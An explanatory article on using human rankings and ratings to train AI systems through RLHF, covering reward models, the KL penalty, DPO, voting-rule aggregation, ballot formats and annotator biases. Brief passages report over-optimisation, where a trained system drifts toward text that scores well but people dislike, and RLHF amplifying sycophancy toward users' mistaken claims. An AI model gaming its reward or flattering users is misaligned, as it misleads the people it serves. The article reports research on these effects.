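# Using Rankings and Ratings by People to Train AI Systems

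## How human judgements become a training signal

Developers train many AI systems, especially language models, partly on people's opinions of the systems' output. A person reads several answers to the same question and ranks them or rates each one. The developer collects thousands of these judgements, fits a model that scores answers in line with them, and then adjusts the system until its answers get high scores. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it came to public notice with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. People disagree about answers, but the model gives each answer only one score, so the procedure has to settle their disagreements. This is a form of voting, and it has the same strengths and faults as voting rules used elsewhere.

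An *annotator* is a person whose judgements a developer collects for training. A *prompt* is the text a user gives the system, and a *response* is one output to that prompt, equivalent to a candidate in an election. A *ranked ballot* orders responses from best to worst, and is called a *pairwise comparison* if it has only two responses. A *score ballot* grades each response on a fixed scale with a limited number of steps, such as 1 to 5. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns many ballots into one ordering, score or choice.

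### Why nobody writes the behaviour down

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In a computer game the score can serve as the reward, but elsewhere somebody has to supply one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody clearly knows how to write "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that maximises the formula but leaves the person dissatisfied. Demonstrating the task doesn't solve the problem when the robot's body is nothing like a human one. However, people can often recognise a good performance even when they can neither define nor demonstrate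 it.

Christiano and colleagues had annotators watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better clip, which took three to five seconds per pair. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers had no obvious reward formula. The annotators judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. A model trained to predict their choices supplied the reward for the rest.

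Good writing is also hard to specify. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) contrasts asking who is president, which has a right answer, with asking which of two short poems about a goldfish is better, which no specification can settle. Training on human judgements rests on an assumption that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted an exception for bare yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. They also expected that some tasks would be too complex for people to evaluate without help from other AI systems.

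Human opinion is no longer the only source of reward. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now reward correct answers directly, and language models make many of the judgements that people used to make. Lambert treats RLHF as one of several stages in training current models, and notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest ones is unknown. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy with little bias and AI judgements are the reverse. This may understate human bias, since the same book lists flattery and long-windedness among the things annotators reward too readily. Using an AI judge also doesn't remove human disagreement, because the judge often works from a written list of principles and, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, somebody has to combine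 people's views to write the list.

### The chain from ballots to a trained system

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT from OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and their method became the pattern for later work. A raw language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so they first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that annotators had written to about 13,000 prompts. The later stages of training started from the resulting model.

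The researchers then had a team of about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, and the training used all of them. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons. They did not count votes separately, so the next step was the first to combine the contractors' opinions. According to Halpern and colleagues, many other developers instead collect several opinions on a pair and keep only the majority's choice.

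The next step is to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Fitting adjusts the network so that the responses annotators chose score higher than the ones they rejected. This usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their scores. Because the network generalises, it can score responses that no annotator has read, which is necessary because later training needs far more scores than people could give. Generalising also matters for voting, because one annotator's opinion on one prompt changes the scores on prompts that other people judged. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from about 72% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which the annotators agreed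 with each other.

In the last step no people take part. The system writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the system towards responses with high scores. A reward model is a reliable guide only near the kind of text it learned from, however. If training pushes too hard, the system drifts towards text that scores well and that people do not like, a failure known as over-optimisation. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Training looks for the system π that makes the following as large as possible:

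average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that π writes to it, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting system. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much π differs from π₀. It is the average, over the responses that π writes, of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], where π(y | x) is the probability that π answers x with y. It is zero when the two systems behave identically, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that π₀ would rarely write. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

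If π can take any form at all, the problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Take two responses that the starting system writes equally often, and let the reward model put one of them ahead by 1. With β = 1, the trained system writes the favourite about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, it writes it about 22,000 times as often. A narrow win in the reward model can thus become a total win in the finished system, and Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors of aggregation can grow at this step in just the same way. (They use β for the reciprocal of the quantity here, so in their paper a large β means a weak penalty.)

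The annotators preferred the responses of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. The method rearranges the exact solution above to solve for the reward. If the best system is the starting system reweighted by the reward, then the reward must equal β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when they are compared. A developer can therefore replace the reward with the log-ratio and fit the language model directly to the annotators' choices, without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the drift penalty remains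 implicitly, through π₀. DPO is simpler to run than training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning, though Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still comes out ahead in practice. DPO changes little as far as voting is concerned, because it still combines conflicting judgements into one system.

### Noise around one truth, or real conflict

Two InstructGPT annotators would have given different answers on roughly one comparison in four. There are two ways to read a figure like that.

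On the first reading, one response really is better, and annotators sometimes choose the other because they misread, get tired or click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues made an assumption of this kind when fitting their reward model, allowing a 10% chance that any given answer was random. If disagreement is noise, annotators are interchangeable, their errors tend to cancel, and more judgements bring the result closer to the truth. The choice of aggregation rule then mostly affects how much data is needed, since most sensible rules will reach the same answer given enough of it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods assume a single true reward function behind everybody's choices.

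The second reading is that the annotators want different things. Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One annotator prefers the blunt response (practise, sleep, stop overthinking) and another prefers the sympathetic one. Both have read carefully, and each would make the same choice next week. A thousand more annotators would give a more precise measure of the split but would not reduce it. The short review of earlier work in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists several sources of disagreement other than mistakes, including ambiguous wording and plural values.

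The fitting procedure is the same whether disagreement between annotators is read as error or as a real difference in preference. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators choose one response over another. If the other 40 made mistakes, the first response is probably a little better. If they did not, 60 people want it and 40 do not, and some of the 40 may object strongly. The reward is the same in both cases because it is fitted only to the 60/40 split. Halpern and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which each annotator makes only one comparison. A population that is indifferent between two responses then produces the same data as one that divides evenly into two camps with strong and opposite views.

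Under the second reading, a reward model is more like the result of an election than a measurement. It favours some people over others, and how far it does so depends on the rule for combining their judgements, however much data is collected. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 ranked ballots on three options in which three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, concludes that choosing the rule is itself a value judgement. Developers who fit a reward model to pooled comparisons have made that judgement, whether or not they meant to. Early technical work by Leike and colleagues expressly set aside the questions of whose preferences should count and how to trade them off, and dealt with one system serving one user.

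Whether disagreement among annotators is noise or a real difference of standards is partly an empirical question, and the usual data are too thin to settle it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate-speech data set with three annotators per post, concedes that a two-to-one split might reflect different standards or one person misreading the post. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, say that treating disagreement as noise is reasonable only if annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and answer through a form that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad response plausibly meet these conditions, but questions of tone, politics or harm often will not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues also raise a third possibility, which no aggregation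 rule can fix, that an annotator has no opinion and answers only because the form asks for one.

Both views of disagreement are much older than AI. In eighteenth-century France, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving candidates points for their places on ranked ballots, while the Marquis de Condorcet compared candidates two at a time by majority. Condorcet's 1785 essay includes both views. It treats jurors as fallible witnesses to one truth, but it also shows that when voters' preferences really differ, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled comparisons as noisy readings of a hidden scale, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their own model in 1952. Christiano and colleagues combined that model with modern neural networks in 2017. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text. Annotators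 picked the best of four responses, and a KL penalty kept the system close to its starting point.

### Five annotators and three responses

In a small example of the problem, five annotators judge three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Each annotator ranks the responses and also scores each one from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Annotators | Ranked ballot, best first | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
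|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A, B, C | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Two | B, C, A | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Each annotator's scores match their ranking, but the scores also show how strongly they prefer one option to another. The three who rank A first score B almost as high, while the two who rank A last give it the lowest score on the scale. All five rank B above C, so the choice is between A and B. Some common rules select A, and others select B.

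## Choosing what to ask: pairs, rankings or scores

The five annotators in the example each filled in two ballots, a ranking and a set of scores. Developers usually pay for only one, and no later counting can recover information that ballot didn't collect. The table shows the same five annotators' opinions on six common types of ballot, assuming they give a thumbs up to anything they would score 4 or 5.

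| Form | The three annotators | The two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice, A or B | A | B |
| Graded comparison, A or B | A, a little better | B, much better |
| Ranking | A, B, C | B, C, A |
| Best and worst | best A, worst C | best B, worst A |
| Score from 1 to 5 | A 5, B 4, C 1 | A 1, B 5, C 3 |
| Thumbs up or down | up for A and B, down for C | up for B, down for A and C |

A beats B by three votes to two on the pairwise form. On the thumbs form, the same five annotators hold the same opinions, but all five approve of B and only three approve of A.

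### Six forms of ballot

A *pairwise choice* records only which of two responses the annotator prefers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the format as simple but warns that it may hide how strong a preference is. It also hides how good the responses are, since a choice between two terrible answers produces the same data as a choice between two excellent ones. One pair is quick to judge, but K responses make K(K−1)/2 pairs, so covering a large set takes many judgements.

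A *graded comparison* also asks how large the difference is. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked annotators to choose response A, response B or neither, and then to say whether the chosen one was a little better or much better. The second question should add little time, because the annotator has already read both responses. The answers still don't show how good either response is on its own, and annotators may disagree about how large a difference counts as "much better".

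*Ranking* four or more responses makes better use of reading time. An annotator who ranks nine responses can read each one once and settle 36 pairs, while judging those pairs separately would involve showing 72 responses. The task is harder, though, because the annotator has to keep all nine in mind, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists expense as the weakness of rankings. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one response is than another, and the order of any two responses can be affected by the others in the set. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two language models rank responses A and B alongside a third, then swapped the third for a different one. The models reversed their order of A and B in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on where the third response appeared.

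Annotators can provide most of a ranking by picking only the best and worst responses in a set. With four responses, these two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs, all except the middle two. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, scored each item by taking the percentage of times annotators picked it as best and subtracting the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

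With a *single score*, the annotator grades each response without seeing the others. Scores record how good each response is, so they show when every response to a prompt is poor, such as when all of them get a 2. Scoring K responses also takes only K judgements. However, small differences are lost when two responses get the same score, and scores depend on the annotator because some people are more lenient than others.

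*Thumbs up or down* is a score on a two-point scale. It takes one click, so companies can ask ordinary users for it. It records whether a response meets each user's own unstated standard, but not differences between responses that both meet it or both fall short. In the table, the three annotators who prefer A to B give both a thumbs up, so their scores don't show that preference.

### How much a ballot contains

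The pairwise results that a ranking implies are not independent. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows and adds no information. Judging the three pairs separately could produce 2³ = 8 different sets of results. Six correspond to rankings, and the other two are cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The gap between the number of possible sets of results and the number of rankings widens quickly as K grows. Nine responses have only 9! = 362,880 possible orders, or about 2 to the power 18.5. A ranking of nine therefore contains at most as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers, about half the number of pairs it implies, which is 36.

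The errors in a ranking are not independent. An annotator who misreads one response out of nine may misjudge all eight pairs that include it. Different people judging those pairs would probably not all make the same mistake. Separate pairs can also expose confusion that a ranking hides. When Llama 3 models judged responses two at a time, Tripathi and colleagues found cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 8% to 11% of cases. A ranking would have forced each of those cases into an order.

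By the same count, picking the best and worst of four responses gives at most as much information as 3.6 yes-or-no answers, and a score on a seven-step scale at most as much as 2.8. The main advantage of scores is that they can be compared across prompts. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether the system handles one prompt better than another. Comparisons can place items on a common scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them all. Scores don't need this chain, as long as a 4 means the same thing from one prompt to the next and from one week to the next.

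People don't always give the same item the same score twice. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowd workers rate how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were on a nine-step scale, and showed them 180 of the terms twice. The same worker gave a different score the second time in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 steps, and changes became more common as the interval between the two ratings grew.

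The same researchers also collected an equal number of best-and-worst judgements on sets of four terms. They split each collection in half at random and checked whether the two halves ranked the terms alike. The correlation between halves was 0.98 for best-and-worst and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for harder items. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-and-worst and 0.17 for ratings. The comparison somewhat favours best-and-worst, because it counts one judgement about four terms the same as one rating of one term. Comparing four chatbot answers of several paragraphs each also takes much more reading than comparing four words.

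### Speed and accuracy

One argument for always collecting scores is that they contain everything comparisons do and more, since a developer can turn scores into an ordering but cannot turn an ordering into scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this argument on seven tasks, including estimating distances between cities, guessing ages from photographs and judging image search results. A hundred crowd workers did each task. Some gave each item a number, and others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value.

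The researchers then converted the numbers into orderings and counted errors. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, workers got 17% of direct comparisons wrong, against 46% of the orderings derived from their numbers. Product slogans have no right answer, so the researchers counted disagreements between workers, and the rates were close, at 29% for direct comparisons and 31% for derived orderings. The earlier argument fails because people evidently have an easier way to compare two things than scoring each one and comparing the scores.

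Scores can still be the better choice, because a comparison gives only a yes-or-no answer and must be much less noisy than a score to be worth as much. Using a statistical model of the two methods, Shah and colleagues showed that as judgements accumulate, the errors of both shrink at the same rate, up to constant factors. The worse method therefore stays worse as more data is collected, and which one is worse depends on how noisy people are at each. They advise trying both on a few items with known answers before choosing.

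Comparing also tends to be quicker. The median worker took 84 seconds to compare the distances and 305 seconds to estimate them. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), where people judged computer-generated gestures, comparing pairs took about six seconds less per page than rating. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed legal documents written by a language model. The median lawyer took 1.92 minutes to choose between two documents and 4.73 minutes to grade one against a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria that each add or subtract points.

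Even when each comparison takes less time than a grade, comparing every pair can take longer overall. At the lawyers' speeds, comparing every pair among five documents would take about 19 minutes and grading all five about 24. With seven documents, comparing would take 40 minutes and grading 33. Developers can avoid this by asking about only some of the pairs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) proposes Swiss InfoGain, a method for choosing the pairs, and reports that it yields more varied and better annotations when the budget is tight.

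### Whether to allow ties

If two responses are equally good, the form can either allow a tie or force a choice. Survey researchers have argued for decades about a similar question, whether to offer a neutral option. According to DeCastellarnau's 2017 review, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, some think a neutral option invites people to stop thinking, while others think leaving it out pushes them into answers they do not believe.

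The case for a tie option seems stronger in AI training, because developers often have only one person judge each pair, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT. If that person has to choose between two equally good responses, the choice is recorded as an ordinary win, and the reward model learns from whatever trivial feature decided it. If many annotators judged the same pair, their choices would split about evenly and the tie would be visible.

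A tie option does not help if the judge rarely uses it. Tripathi and colleagues gave four language models pairs of responses that followed instructions equally well. The models called only 2% to 7% of the pairs ties. When they scored the same responses one at a time, they gave both responses in a pair the same score 85% to 93% of the time. People use the tie option more readily. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), by Bansal, Dang and Grover, human annotators called 31% of pairs equal.

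Developers often discard ties. Bansal and colleagues dropped them before fitting their reward model because the usual fitting method cannot learn from them. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strong preferences are, also discards them, though the paper suggests that ties could serve as evidence of a small difference. Dropping almost a third of the judgements wastes data and removes the pairs that should teach a reward model to give nearly equal scores.

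A tie is ambiguous even if the developer keeps it, because both responses may be good or both may be useless. Scores distinguish these cases but produce more ties. In *Peering Through Preferences*, human annotators gave both responses the same score in 41% of pairs, even though the scale had seven steps. About 80% of their scores were above the midpoint, so they were effectively using a three-step scale for most responses.

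### How many steps, and what to call them

Research on questionnaires has found no single best number of steps for a rating scale. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* repeats rules of thumb from an earlier review: two or three steps give too little information, more than nine are not worthwhile, and an odd number is better where a neutral position makes sense. Studies in DeCastellarnau's review favour five to seven steps, seven to ten, or eleven, and several find no difference. Nearly all the disagreement is about scales with at least five steps, so the choice between five and seven matters less than avoiding two or three.

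A recent experiment points to a similar range. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave 3,434 school students a career-interest questionnaire in ten formats. Adding steps beyond about seven or eight improved reliability only slightly, although a 101-point scale and a continuous line were the most reliable formats. Such results apply only loosely to AI training, because a questionnaire measures a person by combining answers to many questions, while an annotator may give a response just one score.

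The range of a rating scale, as distinct from its number of steps, seems to have little effect on how reliably people score. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score 150 items three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. On all three scales, the reliability of the students' average scores was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the students' averages and those of six language models varied more, from 0.81 on the 0-to-10 scale to 0.85 on the 0-to-5 scale. A developer who plans to mix human and AI scores therefore has a modest reason to prefer the 0-to-5 scale.

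Labels probably deserve more attention than they get. Most of the studies in DeCastellarnau's review find that labeling every step with words makes answers more reliable, though a few find the opposite. Unmistakable end points such as "not at all" and "completely" also help, because they give people at least two shared reference points on the scale. Numbers should run in the same direction as the words, with higher numbers for better responses.

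### When the same responses get both kinds of ballot

Bansal and colleagues collected scores from 1 to 7 and, separately, pairwise choices for responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They checked whether annotators chose the response with the higher score. The scores and choices matched on only 41% of 500 pairs judged by people and 42% of 42,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

This mismatch is less serious than it sounds, because most of it involves ties. In 45% of the pairs judged by people, one form gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two forms picked opposite winners in only 14%. Some of the mismatch may also be ordinary disagreement between people, since different annotators sometimes did the scoring and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues found 63% agreement among people who all used the pairwise form, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Applying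 the same rule to their table for the two forms also gives 63%. Still, when both forms produced a winner, they picked opposite winners a third of the time, which is a high rate for data that developers often treat as interchangeable.

Their explanation is that annotators saw the responses in the mismatched pairs as close in quality, so a small influence could change the result, and that being asked for a score or a comparison changed which qualities they weighed. In their summary, annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In one of their worked examples, however, the annotators who compared responses liked the denser one, and those who scored them marked it down for its density. It seems safer to conclude that the form of the question shifts people's attention than to assume the direction of the shift is known.

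The choice between scores and comparisons also affects how much the finished system appears to improve. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses by Alpaca-7B. Human judges evaluated the chosen responses against those of a stronger model. When the judges compared responses directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When the judges scored the responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same form of feedback may therefore overestimate the improvement.

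Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people use both forms, which removed one source of doubt. Their 33 annotators, students on a graduate computer science course, scored responses from 1 to 5 and made graded comparisons of the same responses at a different time. Two people judged each of 720 pairs from a data set published by Anthropic. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for graded comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the simpler question of which response was better, two people gave the same answer 54% of the time by score and 59% by comparison. The researchers concluded that preference data had no advantage in quality.

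When the same person answered in both forms, the two answers matched 60% of the time and named opposite winners 12% of the time. Changing the form therefore altered answers about as much as changing the person did. Of the pairs on which annotators disagreed sharply under one form, only about a quarter also caused sharp disagreement under the other. Agreement is a limited test, however, because two annotators can agree and both be wrong.

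### Why the experiments point in different directions

*JudgmentBench* had something close to a right answer to check judgements against. Yang, Chen and colleagues instructed a language model to write the documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The 51 lawyers graded documents with rubrics for some tasks and compared them for others. The researchers then pooled the judgements on each task and measured how well the resulting order matched the intended one. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores.

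Pooling makes the gap look larger than it was for any one lawyer. A single comparison favoured the intended document 66.9% of the time, and a pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Lawyers compared each pair of quality levels about 17 times, and if 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right more than 90% of the time. The rubric scores were also checklist totals, and a lawyer giving one overall grade might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against scores in general.

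A more serious problem is that the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. To test the effect of length, the researchers rewrote the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones and asked some of the lawyers to judge 300 of the pairs again. The excellent document had won 70.3% of these comparisons before the rewriting and won 43.7% after it. Length may be part of quality in legal work, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker documents. Even so, much of the lawyers' apparent skill in comparing documents seems to have depended on length, which happened to match quality in the original pairs.

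Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two responses a language model preferred, then added such cues to the other response, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. When they asked the model again, its preference flipped in about 35% of cases if it compared the responses and 9% if it scored them from 1 to 7. In another of their experiments, some responses broke one or more of three formatting rules. An assertive tone made the models much worse at spotting these violations in pairs but hardly affected their scores. This is evidence against the explanation that scoring looks robust merely because it is insensitive.

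These two results are compatible, because putting two responses side by side makes every difference between them easier to see, including the irrelevant ones. Comparison looks reliable when the visible differences go along with quality, as length did in the original legal documents, but unreliable when someone has set those differences against quality. The risk in training is over-optimisation, since the data that looked best at the start may be the easiest for the system to exploit later.

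It also matters whether the judge has a definite standard. A judge can find a broken formatting rule in one response alone, but style has no such standard. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5 judged the writing style of documents, and its order had a rank correlation with human judgements of 0.79 when it compared pairs and 0.61 when it scored documents one at a time. The eight language models that Yang, Chen and colleagues tried on the legal documents also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. So the weakness that Tripathi and colleagues found is not a general reason to have AI judges give scores.

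### Matching the form to the task

Pairs suit responses to the same prompt that differ in ways people can recognise but not easily define, such as tone, persuasiveness or legal judgement. The developer should keep obvious cues like length similar within each pair, let raters mark ties, and keep those ties in the data. Where the strength of a preference matters, as it does for A and B in the example, a graded comparison, which asks how much better one response is, adds little extra work.

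Scores are better than pairs or rankings when annotators can check a response against a stated standard, when the developer needs to know whether any response is good enough, or when the developer wants to compare performance across prompts. A scale with five to seven labelled steps is a sensible default. Repeating some items will show whether annotators' use of the scale changes over time.

Rankings and best-and-worst choices work well for short responses, because a rater can provide many comparisons after reading each response once. With long documents, the difficulty of remembering them all may outweigh the reading saved. Thumbs up or down makes sense mainly when people would otherwise give no feedback, as with users who will not stop to fill in a form.

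Collecting both scores and comparisons is worthwhile if the developer keeps them separate. Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled theirs, treating each pair's two scores and two graded comparisons as four votes on the same question, but agreement rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest combining the two methods differently, by having annotators read a rubric for guidance and then make a comparison instead of adding up points.

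## Order, wording, surface features and missing opinions

Whatever format annotators use, their answers depend partly on more than the quality of the responses, such as which response appears first or which is longer. Some of these influences cancel out over many judgements, but others don't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains the difference using annotators' states of mind. Stress that pushes some answers one way and others the opposite way adds noise, which averaging removes. But if stress pushes most answers the same way, it shifts the average, and collecting more data makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

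Training can turn a small bias in people's judgements into a large one in the system's responses. Suppose rested annotators split evenly between a blunt response and a sympathetic one, but half of the judgements come from tired annotators, 70% of whom choose the sympathetic one. The pooled split is 60/40 in favour of the sympathetic response, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into a reward gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41. If the starting system writes both responses equally often and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the trained system will write the sympathetic one about 58 times as often as the blunt one.

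### Position and neighbouring responses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a data set of human comparisons, annotators favoured the second response over the first by 5.1 percentage points. The response they read last may have made the stronger impression, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its pairs with the two responses swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. Order effects in ordinary surveys are also modest, and according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) they favour later options more often than earlier ones. AI judges seem to favour the first response instead, and those in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) did so in every language and on every criterion.

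Early items may have the advantage instead when the list is long. Someone ranking nine responses can save effort by settling on the first acceptable one, a habit survey researchers call satisficing. The opening of a single response can also influence raters more than the rest of it. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's website for comparing chatbots, lists this among the known biases of preference data.

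Position probably matters most when the annotator has little preference between the options. *Utility Engineering* (2025) suggests that this applies to language models, since a model that picks "A" in both orders may be expressing indifference. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which correctly records the lack of preference.

A mediocre response also looks better next to a bad one. The AI judges tested by Tripathi and colleagues sometimes reversed their ranking of two responses when only a third response changed. Scoring responses one at a time reduces this effect but may not remove it, since an annotator who has just read three poor answers can still compare the fourth with them.

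### The wording of the question

Asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements gets different results from asking whether it should "allow" them, although the two questions are opposites. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) takes this example from survey research and adds that questions of opinion are more prone to such effects than questions of fact. Layout can also change the answers. In an earlier study it describes, annotators who gave both labels on one screen called 41.3% of tweets hate speech and 40.0% offensive. In a version that changed the order of the questions, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%.

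The introduction to a task can also shift people's answers. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people reflected on their lived experience before rating content for harm, and 44 rated content without reflecting first. The mean harm rating was 3.12 with reflection and 2.78 without it. Ratings rose both for people with relevant experience and for those without it. Neither figure is obviously correct, because reflection may have helped people notice real harms or may have primed them to look for harm.

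### Length, formatting and tone

Length is easy to see and often goes with useful content, which makes it a tempting shortcut. Yang, Chen and colleagues used the drop in win rate after they lengthened the weaker legal documents to estimate how much of the better documents' advantage went with length. They assumed that being longer helps the better document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, in percentage points, the better documents' win rates before and after the rewriting are:

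50 + Q + L = 70.3
50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the advantage over a coin toss was associated with length. The share not associated with length has a 95% interval of 6% to 57%. The size of the length difference hardly mattered in the original comparisons. Lawyers picked the better document 64% of the time when the word counts were closest and 66% when they were furthest apart, which suggests that they responded mainly to which document was longer.

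The preference for longer responses varies a good deal between data sets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds only a weak link between length and being chosen, while in *PRIMEAPE*, annotators judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer response 85.6% of the time. Training can amplify even a moderate preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a system trained with an English reward model came to write responses much longer than those typical of the reward model's training data. The paper attributes this to the annotators' preference for longer responses, and gives the same explanation for an increase in formatting such as headings and lists.

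Evidence on tone is thinner. *compar:IA* lists confident wording, emojis, a conversational style and fast response times as likely advantages, but doesn't report how large their effects are. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, chosen responses were slightly more likely to sound joyful or loving, and rejected ones were slightly more likely to sound angry. *PARIKSHA* has some indirect evidence about confident mistakes. When both responses contained invented facts, people still picked a winner 53% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI judge.

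### Agreement, mood and fatigue

Annotators may reward a response for agreeing with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives two reasons. An annotator may find agreement kinder even when the user is wrong, or may share the user's mistake and reward a response for confirming it. The second effect should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three data sets endorsed users' claims. They took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was +10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data set, and +8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts. It was only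 +1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

Much of this preference is appropriate, since a response should agree with a user who is right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Invalid moral or interpersonal claims are a better test of flattery. For these, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The large gap in Chatbot Arena is consistent with people rewarding agreement with their own views, but the three data sets also differ in prompts and instructions.

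Fatigue makes annotators repeat labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators across successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. When a form shows two responses in random order, a tired annotator who keeps clicking "first response" adds noise but doesn't favour any particular response. If annotators give scores instead, the same habit pulls the scores towards the number they keep repeating.

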